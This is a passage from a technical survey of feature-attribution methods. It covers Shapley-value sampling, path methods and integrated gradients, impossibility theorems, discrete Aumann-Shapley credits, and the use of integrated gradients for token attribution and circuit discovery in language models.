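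Reversal can also make an estimate worse. According to the climate study, it reduces the error for a feature only if the feature's credits under an ordering and its reverse are negatively correlated. In a model that outputs 1 when at least two of three features are on, the second feature to jump gets all the credit, and it is still second after the reversal. The reversed ordering takes as much computation as a new one and adds no information. To check the sampling, the study used a simple climate model, FaIR, with 14 factors, few enough to compute the exact values from all 16,384 combinations.

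Other work spreads the sample more evenly over the possible orderings. Ranking the coordinates of a random direction gives an ordering, and the opposite direction gives the reversed ordering. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) uses sets of directions at right angles to one another, which gave more accurate estimates than independent orderings or reversed pairs in all of its tests.

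Owen's integral can be estimated without sampling orderings. *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020) draws a probability $q$, switches each feature other than $i$ on with probability $q$, and records the effect of then switching $i$ on. In the running table, $q = ¼$ and $q = ¾$ give expected effects of 3 and 5 for $x_1$, which average to 4. Spacing the values of $q$ evenly removes some of the randomness. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) builds a newer sampler on the same integral. If each feature has its own random subsets, the credits need not sum to the change in output. Sampling orderings avoids this and uses each intermediate output twice, once after a jump and once before the next.

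### Orderings that pass through regions with little data

More samples bring the estimate closer to the model's Shapley value, but the model may be unreliable at the inputs the orderings visit. Ward and colleagues tested this problem most directly. They added training points away from the diagonal, and the credits changed.

The original 600 points came from two bell-shaped clusters, centred at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and stretched along the diagonal. The true probability of class 2 is

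$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\tanh\Bigl(8\bigl(x_2 - g(x_1)\bigr)\Bigr), \qquad g(x_1) = 1 - x_1 - \bigl(4(x_1 - \tfrac12)\bigr)^{11}.$$

The function $g$ marks the boundary between the classes. Near the centre, the boundary runs along the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, so both features matter equally. Away from the centre, the eleventh power dominates and the boundary becomes almost vertical, so only $x_1$ matters.

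Ward and colleagues retrained the trees after adding 25, then 100, then 200 points spread uniformly over the square. They used only the original 600 points as baselines and averaged the credits over them.

| Added points | Average over orderings | Straight line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | nearly equal credit | nearly equal credit |
| 25 | credit shifts towards $x_1$ | smaller shift towards $x_1$ |
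| 100 | $x_1$ gets up to more than 2 times the credit of $x_2$ | little further change |
| 200 | $x_1$ gets up to about 6 times the credit of $x_2$ | relatively stable |

Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to the staircase paths passing through regions with little data. They think it was luck that the credits were equal before any points were added, because decision trees happen to extrapolate fairly sensibly. They suspect a smoother model would have done worse.

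The rival reading is that the added points taught the model the true probabilities, and Ward and colleagues describe the points as a way to illuminate those probabilities in the wider region. The formula gives the expected size of the effect. The true probability is almost exactly 0 at (0, 0) and (0, 1), and almost exactly 1 at (1, 0) and (1, 1), so $x_1$ gets almost all the credit between (0, 0) and (1, 1) under both orderings. Along the straight line, the probability changes only near the centre, where the features matter equally, so each gets about ½. The ratio of 6 is therefore a move towards the correct average over orderings, and the unequal credits at 200 points describe the true function better than the equal credits at the start.

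The formula also shows that the two methods would still disagree with unlimited data, so the gap between them does not measure the model's uncertainty. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that, before the extra points were added, the average over orderings was wrong about the true function and the credits gave no sign of this. Ward and colleagues report one random draw of background points at each size, so their results do not show how much the credits vary between draws. Repeated draws would show whether the ratio changed because of noise or learning, since noise would push it in both directions and learning would push it in one.

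### Inferring a model's behaviour from its credits

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limitation that more samples or training data cannot remove. They ask whether someone who sees only the credits can tell how the model behaves near the input. For example, a loan applicant might want to know whether a higher credit score would improve their chances, and a hospital might want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis.

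The theorem applies to every method that is complete and linear. Linearity means only that, in an additive model, each feature gets the credit it would get by itself. Suppose the user must decide from the credits whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. The user's worst-case success rate on models where the output rises and their worst-case success rate on models where it falls add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. The model class must contain simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks do.

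Two models with a single feature show the reason. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. The first model outputs $2x$. The second outputs $6x$ up to $x = 0.5$ and $4 - 2x$ after that. Both go from 0 to 2, so by completeness the feature's credit is 2 in both. Near the input, though, the first model's output rises with $x$ and the second's falls. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that for any behaviour near the input and any credit, some model in the class has both.

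The theorem also applies to averages over paths, because every path method is complete and linear, and averaging preserves both properties. In the one-feature example, there is nothing to reorder, so every path gives the same credit, and that credit is still uninformative about the slope.

The theorem holds for each complete and linear method separately, including on models where all such methods agree. It therefore does not show that disagreement among attribution methods is unavoidable, a common summary that Sarpong and Commey also give.

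A worst-case theorem doesn't rule out that credits are more informative for the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset, computed credits for 20 test examples per network, and used the credits to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the input, such as the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

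The proof assumes continuous inputs, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect the result to extend to discrete features with more than a few values. Their experiments left out categorical features. The example above cannot occur in a model whose only input is an on/off feature, because the model has only two possible outputs and the feature's credit is exactly the difference between them.

When features interact, averaging over orderings can still mislead. Suppose a model outputs 0 with both features off, −3 with only $x_1$ on, 1 with only $x_2$ on and 4 with both on. Switching $x_1$ on lowers the output by 3 if it happens first and raises it by 3 if it happens second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two changes, is 0. A user might conclude that $x_1$ is irrelevant, but removing it when both features are on lowers the output from 4 to 1. The ordering in which $x_1$ jumps last gives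 it a credit of 3, which equals the effect of removing it.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when two features carry nearly the same information, so that equally accurate models can rank them in opposite orders, no ranking can match each model, stay the same across models and still put one of the two features above the other. The proof is a few lines long, and the proof checker Lean has verified it. Averaging over orderings within one model cannot resolve this disagreement between models.

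For questions about behaviour near the input, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on nearby inputs instead of interpreting credits. This can take many model evaluations for continuous features. They estimate that about 20,000 would detect, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, whether any of ten features changes the output by more than 1% when it moves by 5%, assuming the output cannot change faster than the input. Testing an on/off feature takes one extra model call, with that feature switched off and the others unchanged.

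## Splitting each jump into smaller steps

A count that goes from 0 to 2 can stop at 1 or skip it, and the choice affects the credits even after averaging over all orderings.

Take the model $f(a,b) = a^2b$, where $a$ is a count and $b$ is on or off, with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 1). The output rises from 0 to 4. If $a$ moves one unit at a time, there are three routes:

| Route | Credit of $a$ | Credit of $b$ |
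| --- | --- | --- |
| $a$, $a$, $b$ | 0 | 4 |
| $a$, $b$, $a$ | 3 | 1 |
| $b$, $a$, $a$ | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 7/3 | 5/3 |

If $a$ jumps straight from 0 to 2, only the first and last routes remain, and their average attribution is 2 for each feature. The middle route attributes more to $a$ than to $b$ because $b$ switches on when $a^2$ is 1, a quarter of its final value.

Along the straight line, $a = 2t$ and $b = t$, so $b$ gets $\int_0^1 (2t)^2\,dt = 4/3$ and $a$ gets 8/3. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that the straight line divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, here 2 and 1. The credit of $a$ is 2 with whole jumps, 7/3 with unit steps and 8/3 on the straight line.

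### Finer steps approach the straight line

Cut each unit of $a$ into $m$ equal steps, so that $a$ takes $2m$ steps of size $1/m$. Keep $b$ as a single jump, since the output is proportional to $b$ and splitting its jump would not change the average credits. In a random arrangement, the jump of $b$ is equally likely to come after 0, 1, 2, … or $2m$ steps of $a$. If it comes after $k$ steps, $a$ equals $k/m$ and $b$ gets $k^2/m^2$. The average is

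$$A_b = \frac{1}{2m+1}\sum_{k=0}^{2m}\frac{k^2}{m^2} = \frac43 + \frac{1}{3m}.$$

This is 5/3 for unit steps, 3/2 for half steps and 1.37 for tenths, and it approaches the straight line's 4/3.

Sun and Sundararajan explain the limit geometrically. Averaging over orderings gives the expected credit from a random walk along the edges of a box, from the baseline corner to the input corner. On a fine grid inside the box, most random walks stay close to the diagonal, so for sufficiently regular functions their average credits approach those of the straight-line path.

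Suppose two features take $m$ steps each. Halfway through a random route, each feature has covered half its distance on average, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{2m-1})$ of the full distance. That is 50% for one step each, 11% for 10 and 3.5% for 100. Because the routes crowd together as the steps get smaller, a single random route on a very fine grid gives nearly the same credits as the average over all routes.

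A count of gene copies cannot be split into steps smaller than one copy. The unit-step credit of 5/3 uses only the model's outputs at 0, 1 and 2 copies, but the straight-line path also requires extending the model to the values in between. If the extension is $a^2$, $b$ gets 4/3. If straight segments join the values 0, 1 and 4, $b$ gets 3/2.

### Treating each unit as a separate player

Averaging equally over all unit-step routes is the discrete Aumann-Shapley method. It treats every unit of every feature as a separate player, computes the players' Shapley values, and gives each feature the total for its units. The example has three players. The two units of $a$ get 7/6 each, and the single unit of $b$ gets 5/3.

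The method does not require listing the routes. Let feature $i$ have $x_i$ units, $X$ in total, and let $z$ be a point at which $Z$ units have been added. A random route passes through $z$ with probability

$$P(z) = \frac{\prod_i \binom{x_i}{z_i}}{\binom{X}{Z}},$$

and its next step raises feature $i$ with probability $(x_i - z_i)/(X - Z)$. The product of the two probabilities is the weight of that step in the flow formula of Moulin and Vohra. In the example, a route reaches (1, 0) with probability 2/3 and then raises $b$ with probability 1/2, so a third of the routes switch $b$ on when $a = 1$.

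Additivity and the dummy rule alone do not determine the weights. Sprumont (2005), in *On the discrete version of the Aumann-Shapley cost-sharing method*, proved that adding a condition called no merging or splitting determines them. In cost sharing, the condition means that people can never lower their bill by dividing an order among several names or by combining their orders under one name.

For models, the equivalent is a change in how a data file records a feature. Suppose $a$ counts copies of a genetic variant, one from each parent. One file has a single column with the value 2, and another has two on/off columns, $a_1$ and $a_2$, with the model $(a_1 + a_2)^2 b$. The person and the predictions are the same in both files. With whole jumps, the single column gets a credit of 2, but the two columns get 7/6 each, or 7/3 together, so splitting the column moves a credit of 1/3 from $b$ to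 the variant. With unit steps, the variant gets 7/3 in both files.

Splitting can also lower a feature's credit. Suppose the output is 1 when $b$ is on and the person has at least one copy. The single column then gets 1/2, while the two columns get 1/3 together. So under the whole-jump rule, whoever designs the data file can make a feature look more or less important without changing the model's behaviour.

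With many features, splitting one could also leave its own credit unchanged but shift credit between the others. Bahel and Trudeau give a cost-sharing example in which one person's split leaves that person's bill the same and lowers another's from 2 to 1, so the second person could pay the first to split. Their stronger condition requires that a split change nobody's share. They also show that Sprumont's uniqueness result fails when costs also depend on who takes part, because infinitely many rules then resist splitting and merging. In the standard setting, *Monotonicity and the Aumann-Shapley cost-sharing method in the discrete case* (Albizuri, Díez and Sarachu, 2014) derives the same method as Sprumont from no merging or splitting and a monotonicity condition.

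The condition applies only to units that are perfect substitutes, meaning that the output depends on their sum. It doesn't determine whether to treat "never fails" as one feature or two. When each word is either masked or present, every feature has a single unit and the method gives the Shapley value.

It also assumes that the unit is natural. If $a$ is a length of time, $b$ gets a credit of 1.67 when $a$ is recorded as 2 weeks and 1.38 when it is recorded as 14 days (with the model adjusted to match). The straight line gives $b$ 1.33 in both cases.

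### Symmetry and rescaling

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues used symmetry to argue for the straight-line path. Two features are symmetric if swapping them never changes the model's output. A method preserves symmetry if it gives symmetric features equal credit whenever their baseline values match and their input values match. The researchers claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

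Lerma and Lucas (2021) showed in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that symmetry determines the path only for features that start and end at the same values. For $x_1x_2$ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the two credits are the areas below and above the path, so a path with unequal areas breaks symmetry. A path that weaves across the diagonal might still have equal areas, so Lerma and Lucas rule it out with a function that varies only between two consecutive crossings, where one feature stays larger than the other. The credits for that function are unequal, so the two features must stay equal along the whole path.

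If the features have different endpoints, the condition does not restrict the path. Lerma and Lucas construct a path that is straight when the endpoints match and curved otherwise. Between (0, 0) and (2, 1), it is $a = t + t^2$, $b = t^2$, which gives credits of 2.37 and 1.63 for $a^2b$. They regard the example as artificial and see no reason to use it instead of the straight line, but it disproves the uniqueness claim. They wrongly state that their construction always gives a monotone path. Between (0, 0) and (3, 1), both features first fall below zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a similar counterexample that is always monotone.

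Lundstrom and Razaviyayn first tried a stronger symmetry condition, under which exchanging two features in the model and in both endpoints must exchange their credits. This also fails to single out the straight line, because a staircase satisfies the condition if its mirror image is used for the exchanged endpoints. Combining the original condition with affine scale invariance does single out the straight line. Affine scale invariance requires that credits not change when someone converts a feature to other units or moves its zero point, as in a change from Fahrenheit to Celsius.

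The proof has two steps:

1. Rescale every feature so that its baseline is 0 and its input is 1. Since rescaling cannot change the credits, the path between any two endpoints must be a stretched copy of one path from (0, …, 0) to (1, …, 1).
2. On that path, every pair of features starts and ends together, so symmetry forces them all to move together. The path is the straight line.

In the example, counting $a$ in pairs turns the input (2, 1) into (1, 1) and the model into $4a^2b$. Symmetry now applies and requires the diagonal path.

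The theorem covers only methods that use a single monotone path, so it does not exclude the Shapley value, which satisfies both conditions but averages over many paths. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn exclude it in another theorem with a condition called proportionality, which requires credits to be proportional to the feature values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For $(a+b)^3$ at (2, 1), the output is 27, so proportional credits are 18 and 9. The straight line and unit steps both give these credits, while whole jumps give 17 and 10. Integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies proportionality together with completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity and affine scale invariance. Unit steps fail the rescaling condition, as the example of weeks and days shows.

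Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality seems more natural for dividing costs than for explaining models, and they doubt that any single method is best. Sun and Sundararajan note that a theorem of this kind covers all functions but may not distinguish two methods on the one function an analyst wants to explain. For instance, one set of conditions that leads to the Shapley value includes demand monotonicity. On $a^2b$ with a zero baseline, the whole-jump average gives $a$ half of the output and the straight line gives it two thirds. Both credits grow as $a$ grows, so demand monotonicity gives no reason to prefer either method.

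### Moving probability instead of values

Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, make the path continuous without inventing new feature values. Their method, Reveal-IG, starts with each feature spread over the values it takes in the training data, then gradually shifts the probability towards the value in the input. For a feature with observed value $x_i$, the probability of a candidate value $z$ is proportional to

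$$p(z)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(z - x_i)^2}{\tau_i}\right),$$

where $p(z)$ is how often $z$ occurs in the data and $\tau_i$ is a temperature. At a high temperature the feature keeps roughly its usual distribution, and as the temperature falls the probability concentrates on $x_i$. If 0, 1 and 2 copies are equally common and the person has 2, the probabilities at $\tau = 2$ are 8%, 35% and 57%.

Let $G$ be the model's expected output when each feature is drawn independently from its current distribution. The credit of feature $i$ is

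$$A_i = \int \frac{\partial G}{\partial \tau_i}\,d\tau_i ,$$

and the credits add up to the change in $G$. The model runs only on feature values that occur in the data, and the method needs no gradient of the model, so it also works for decision trees. To keep features from revealing their values at different rates, Murphy and Shrestha lower each temperature so that the feature's entropy (a measure of how spread out its distribution is) falls by the same fraction at each step. For images, they give each pixel a bell-shaped distribution whose centre moves from zero to the pixel's value while its standard deviation shrinks from 1 to 0.25.

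Murphy and Shrestha also directly tested the effect of splitting a jump. SHAP reveals each feature in one step. They divided each reveal into $k$ steps that remove equal amounts of uncertainty and averaged over the possible routes. With $k = 1$ this is SHAP, and as $k$ grows it approaches a continuous path like Reveal-IG's. With two features and $k = 2$, there are six routes.

The test used functions of two features, including a pattern of concentric rings that looks the same in every direction. Around a circle in this pattern, SHAP's credits showed extra ripples aligned with the axes, which faded towards Reveal-IG's level as $k$ increased. Murphy and Shrestha do not claim that fewer ripples make the credits more correct. They add that SHAP has the advantage that it doesn't require choosing a path between the steps.

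The image experiments compared Reveal-IG with other gradient methods but not with KernelSHAP. One test restores the pixels with the most positive credit to a blurred image, then removes them in the same order. The score is higher when the target class's output rises quickly during restoration and falls quickly during removal. On 1,000 photographs and the ResNet-50 network, Reveal-IG scored 0.234, the next-best method 0.104 and integrated gradients 0.076. On a vision transformer the scores were 0.495, 0.269 and 0.209. Reveal-IG also came first in a test of whether the summed credits of random sets of pixels predict the effect of removing them, but on ResNet-50 its correlation was only 0.08, against 0.04 for the next-best method. When pixels were ranked by the size of their credit, ignoring the sign, Blur-IG, which gradually sharpens a blurred image, did slightly better than Reveal-IG on ResNet-50.

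Much of the advantage depends on stopping before the actual image. With a final standard deviation of 1/256 instead of 0.25, the first score fell from 0.234 to 0.124 and the correlation from 0.080 to 0.035, both close to the results of the best competing method. The method therefore does best when it explains the average output over noisy copies of the image.

The comparison with KernelSHAP used small neural networks trained on three tabular datasets, with 1,000 test examples each. In each cell below, KernelSHAP comes first and Reveal-IG second.

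| Measure | Bike sharing | California housing | Wine quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed insertion (higher is better) | 1.010 / 0.973 | 2.348 / 2.183 | 1.505 / 1.438 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.378 / 0.367 | 0.448 / 0.525 | 0.638 / 0.665 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.848 / 0.817 | 1.018 / 1.074 | 1.008 / 0.928 |
| Sensitivity to small input changes (lower is better) | 4.122 / 2.474 | 8.582 / 6.790 | 3.932 / 2.188 |

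Signed insertion measures whether revealing features with positive credit first raises the prediction, compared with revealing those with negative credit first. Sufficiency is the error left when the model keeps only the top 20% of features, and comprehensiveness is the change when it loses them. KernelSHAP did best on signed insertion for all three datasets, though the confidence intervals overlap. Results on sufficiency and comprehensiveness were mixed.

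Reveal-IG's clear advantage was its stability, but stable credits can still be wrong. LIME, which fits a simple model around each input, was the most stable method on the bike data and scored only 0.082 on signed insertion. Some of KernelSHAP's instability may be sampling error, since it used 512 samples per explanation. That error should be smallest on the housing data, whose 8 features have only 256 subsets, and the relative gap in stability was smallest there.

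Reveal-IG is slow. An image explanation took about 1.1 seconds, compared with 0.165 seconds for integrated gradients. On the bike data it took about 1.5 seconds, while integrated gradients, KernelSHAP and LIME took 1 to 3 milliseconds.

Completeness holds only for the expected output. In the tabular experiments, each feature started at 99% of its usual entropy and ended at 5%, so the credits sum to something slightly different from the change between the average prediction and the actual one. The gap can be larger than these percentages suggest. Suppose each feature in the running table is on half the time, so that the expected output should rise from 3.5 to 9, a change of 5.5. At 99% entropy, the probability of "on" is already 0.56 and the expected output is 4.04. At 5% entropy, the expected output is 8.93, so the credits sum to about 4.9. Drawing the features independently also ignores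 correlations, so the model can still receive combinations of values that never occur together.

Murphy and Shrestha treated every tabular feature as a number. For categories, they propose a similarity that only records whether two values are equal, but they did not test it. With this similarity, lowering the temperature would move probability from the usual mix of categories to the observed one, leaving the other categories in their usual proportions. One number per feature, the share of probability moved so far, would then describe the whole distribution, and the expected output would be linear in each share. The expected output would therefore be a multilinear extension whose "off" state is a random draw from the data. If all the shares stay equal as they grow, the credits are Shapley values, and dividing each reveal into more steps does not change them. Reveal-IG's credits could differ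 from SHAP's only if the features followed different schedules.

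## Straight lines between two texts in a language model

The vectors that a language model uses for its tokens can change gradually even though the tokens cannot. To apply integrated gradients to a text, an analyst chooses a baseline vector for every position, usually the vector of a padding token, the vector of a mask token or all zeros. All positions then move together in a straight line from the baseline to the vectors of the actual words. Each coordinate of each vector counts as a feature, and a word's credit is the sum over its coordinates. If $e_i$ is the vector of word $i$, $b$ the baseline vector and $f$ the output, the credit is

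$$A_i = \sum_k (e_{ik} - b_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{ik}}\bigl(b + t(e - b)\bigr)\,dt .$$

Every word reaches its final vector at the same moment, so the analyst does not have to choose an ordering or jump times. But between the two ends the model receives vectors that do not correspond to any word, and its behaviour there determines the credits.

### How the network fills the gap between two words

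Let $p$ and $q$ be the fractions of the way that two words have travelled from the baseline. The functions $pq$ and $p^2q$, which agree on every on/off input but divide the credit differently along the straight line, are both cases of $f = g(p)\,q$, where $g$ is a smooth curve from $g(0) = 0$ to $g(1) = 1$. The curve describes how strongly the network reacts to the first word's vector on its way from the baseline. On the straight line $p = q = t$, so

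$$A_2 = \int_0^1 g(t)\,dt, \qquad A_1 = \int_0^1 t\,g'(t)\,dt = 1 - \int_0^1 g(t)\,dt .$$

The second word's credit is the area under the curve. If the curve rises as soon as the first vector leaves the baseline, the area is large and the second word gets most of the credit. If it rises only when the vector has almost reached its endpoint, the first word gets most of the credit. The curve can also rise above its final value, for example when the vectors partway along resemble a stronger word. If $g$ averages 1.5, the first word's credit is −½ and the second's is 1½. Averaging over the two orderings would still give each word ½.

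Since training does little to determine $g$ between its ends, whether the resulting credits are still useful is an empirical question.

### Zero vectors in ordinary language models

*Jacobian Scopes* tests the straight line on six open-weight language models. Its criticism of integrated gradients began with one example, in which Llama 3.2 predicts that a person is "liberal". The plain gradient at the actual input points to the word "Columbia", while integrated gradients from a zero baseline gave the largest scores to the earliest words.

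The researchers plotted the gradient at several points on the line. About 1% of the way along, the gradients were large and concentrated on the first positions, fading roughly exponentially through the text. They attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of these models to attend heavily to the first tokens whatever those tokens are. At intermediate points, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. From this example they argue that much of the path is off-distribution, but they did not measure how far the points were from the training data.

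They did measure how well each method finds the tokens that a prediction depends on. They used 1,000 story passages whose last word the model must predict, and 1,000 German passages with English translations. For each passage, they removed the 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with the highest scores and recorded the fall in the log-probability of the correct word. A larger fall means that the method found tokens that matter more to the prediction. One of the rival methods, input × gradient, uses the gradient only at the actual text, the end point of the path. Both methods multiply the gradient by the same vectors, so comparing them isolates the effect of averaging along the line.

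In each cell below, integrated gradients comes first and input × gradient second. The researchers removed tokens in two ways, by replacing their vectors with zeros or with the vector of a padding token.

| Model | Stories, zeros | Translation, zeros | Stories, padding | Translation, padding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.19 / 1.28 | 1.04 / 1.04 | 1.36 / 1.61 | 1.27 / 1.46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 / 1.12 | 0.61 / 0.77 | 0.77 / 1.32 | 0.70 / 1.02 |
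| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.71 / 1.72 | 1.36 / 1.35 | 2.06 / 2.06 | 2.08 / 2.09 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.39 / 1.39 | 1.12 / 1.11 | 1.80 / 1.81 | 1.80 / 1.80 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 / 1.56 | 0.87 / 1.36 | 0.81 / 0.80 | 1.02 / 1.03 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.50 / 1.70 | 1.34 / 1.17 | 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.42 / 0.43 |

On the Llama models, averaging along the line was worse in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the other. On the Qwen models it made no difference. On the Gemma models the result depended on how the researchers removed tokens, and the one clear win for integrated gradients, on translation with Gemma 3 4B, disappeared when they replaced tokens with padding. Replacing tokens with zeros should have favoured integrated gradients, because its baseline was the same zero vector. Averaging took about 20 times the computation, since it needs 20 gradients instead of one, but overall it did no better and sometimes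 did much worse.

The off-distribution explanation is less well supported than the scores. The benchmark's 20 points start 5% of the way along the line, so they miss the region near 1% where the distortion was worst. The researchers also scored each word by the norm of its vector of coordinate credits instead of by their sum. This discards the signs, so the scores no longer add up to the change in output.

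Using the length may inflate the early part of the path. These models rescale each vector to a standard size before a layer processes it. Suppose a word has the vector (1, 1) and a model rescales it to length 1, then outputs the first coordinate. The output is the same all along the line from zero, so the word should get no credit. But at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way, the two coordinates get credit at rates of $0.35/\alpha$ and $-0.35/\alpha$, which is 35 and −35 at 1%. The rates sum to zero everywhere, but the length of the vector they form is very large near the baseline. Real models also pass the unscaled vector forward, so the cancellation would be only partial. A rerun with sums instead of lengths would show how much of the problem comes from the path.

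### A baseline that the model has met in training

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, published in August 2026, attributes the problem to the baseline rather than the straight line. Its diffusion language model, Steerling-8B, uses the mask token as the baseline for integrated gradients. Training divides a text into blocks and draws a separate masking rate between 0% and 100% for each block, so the model is trained on texts with almost any proportion of words hidden. The developers argue that the path therefore runs through states that occurred in training.

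The argument holds for the start of the path but not for the middle, since training inputs never blend a mask with a word. The function $g$ above is as unconstrained in this model as in any other, except that training shaped $g(0)$.

The developers also define a word's importance as the fall in the output when a mask replaces that word alone, and they require scores to predict this fall, which these credits generally cannot do. In the running table, switching $x_1$ off lowers the output from 9 to 3, and switching $x_2$ off lowers it from 9 to 2. The falls are 6 and 7, which sum to 13. The credits from any complete method sum to 9, so at least one must differ from the corresponding fall. The straight line through $2p + 3q + 4pq$ gives credits of 4 and 5.

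The benefit of the trained mask for input attribution has been argued for but not yet measured. The paper's four interpretability metrics all concern the human-readable concepts inside the model, such as whether it detects the right ones and how much of its output passes through them. None of them tests the credit assigned to input words. If trained masks do help, the gain should be clearest for methods that stay on partly masked texts, because the model was trained on such texts.

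### From one prompt to another

Researchers also use straight lines to find circuits, the small sets of internal connections that a model relies on for a task. They compare two prompts, such as "The book on the table" and "The books on the table", and ask which connections make the model favour a singular verb after the first. They measure the output as the probability of singular verbs minus that of plural verbs. The second prompt is the baseline, so both ends of the path are ordinary text and only the points between them are artificial.

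The direct way to test a connection is to replace its activation (the numbers passing through it) with the activation from the other prompt and rerun the model, which takes one run per connection. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all connections from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies each activation's change by the gradient at one of the prompts, so the estimate fails where that gradient is zero. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced EAP-IG, which averages the gradient along a straight line between the two prompts' word vectors. This also allows analysts to explain the change in the model's whole set of predicted probabilities, measured by KL divergence. The divergence is at its minimum, zero, at the original prompt, so its gradient is zero there, but the gradient is not generally zero at points between the prompts.

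The straight line between two prompts can be drawn through the inputs or through the activations. Interpolating the inputs blends the prompts' word vectors and lets the model compute every later activation, so one set of runs serves all connections. Interpolating the activations moves one layer's activations in a straight line from one prompt's values to the other's and runs only the rest of the model. This requires separate runs for each layer, and the line can pass through combinations of activations that no input produces. *EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes EAP-IG as interpolating activations.

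A small example shows how the scores can differ. Let $t$ go from 0 to 1 as the input moves from one prompt to the other, and let two activations be $a = t$ and $b = t^2$. The output is $ab$, which rises from 0 to 1.

| Method | Credit of $a$ | Credit of $b$ | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpolated inputs, total change × average gradient | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Interpolated inputs, conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
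| Interpolated activations | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

EAP-IG with interpolated inputs uses the rule in the top row. It averages the gradient over equal steps of $t$, although $b$ moves slowly at first and quickly later, so its scores are not credits along any path and need not sum to the change. Conductance multiplies the gradient at each step by the activation's movement during that step, which gives the true path credit along the curve that the activations trace. Interpolating the activations also gives a true path credit, along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

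Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, prove that the averaging rule can put connections in the wrong order. They consider outputs that are sums of separate branches, where one branch should outrank another if replacing it changes the output more. Suppose one branch computes $y = t^2$ and adds $y^2$ to the output, and another computes $z = t$ and adds $0.8z$. Replacing the first changes the output by 1, and replacing the second changes it by 0.8. The averaging rule scores them ⅔ and 0.8, reversing the order, while conductance scores them 1 and 0.8. For a sum of branches, any true path credit equals the change in output from replacing the branch, because credits in additive models do not depend on the path.

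Their experiments show a smaller benefit than the theorem might suggest. They used two GPT-2 models, two Pythia models and three tasks, including the verb task. For each task they drew four sets of 1,000 prompt pairs, found a circuit from each set, and measured how many connections the circuits shared. Circuits found with conductance overlapped at least as much as those found with EAP-IG. Both kinds of circuit reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, so the gain was in stability rather than accuracy. The choice of prompts had a much larger effect. In GPT-2 small, the sentence templates for the verb task fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no connections in common.

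In *Matryoshka Attribution* (September 2026), Arora, Acharya and colleagues compared the averaging rule with conductance on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which covers twelve task-model pairs. They reported that the two seem to agree strongly, but gave no figure. They call the averaging rule technically incorrect and suggest that it works because activations move by similar amounts at each step. Both rules interpolate the inputs, so the comparison does not directly test interpolating activations. But if their explanation is right, a layer's activations follow nearly a straight line at constant speed when the inputs do, so interpolating the activations would visit nearly the same points.

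MIB tests a ranking of components by keeping the top 0.1%, then 0.2%, and so on up to all of them, and replacing the rest with values from the other prompt. The score is the area under the curve of the share of the full model's output difference that remains at each step. Arora and colleagues' method, which learns the ranking by gradient descent, scored 5.6 on the leaderboard for connections, against 1.95 for the next entry. The method is related to integrated gradients. In expectation, its first training step under plain gradient descent gives the straight-line scores with each point weighted by $6t(1-t)$, which is largest at the middle of the line, and then shifts all scores by the same amount. Later steps train on nearly the same quantity that the benchmark measures.

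The gap between 5.6 and 1.95 overstates the difference. The surviving share can far exceed 1, and large circuits account for most of the area, so even a random ranking scores about 0.25. Arora and colleagues therefore added a measure that rewards small circuits that still give the right answer. On that measure, their standard version beat integrated gradients for some kinds of component and came close behind it for others.

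### Bending the line around flat regions

Zhang and colleagues looked for a path that adapts to the model. They examined one connection in GPT-2 on a task where the model must identify which of two named people receives something. Along the straight line, the gradient was close to zero in the first and last fifths. Of the five evaluation points 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, only 0.4 and 0.6 lie well inside the middle part, where the gradient is larger.

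EAP-GP starts at the original prompt's activation. At each step it computes the squared difference between the model's current output and its output at the other prompt's activation, and moves the activation one unit in the direction that reduces this difference fastest. The score is the total change in activation times the average gradient at the points visited. On six datasets and three sizes of GPT-2, the resulting circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than those from earlier gradient methods, by up to 17.7% on a single dataset. Measured against circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, their precision and recall were similar to or better than those of the earlier methods.

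Flat stretches do not make path credits wrong, because the output does not change where the gradient along the line is zero. They cause errors when a method samples only a few points, but sampling more points on the straight line would also fix that. Zhang and colleagues intend their path to end at the other prompt's activation, but it may not get there. Their update rule only brings the outputs closer together, and five steps of one unit cannot cover a distance of more than five. Even if the path reaches that activation, multiplying the total change by an average gradient does not give credits that sum to the change in output. The improvement in circuits may be real, but the scores are a heuristic for ranking connections, not a division of the output among them.

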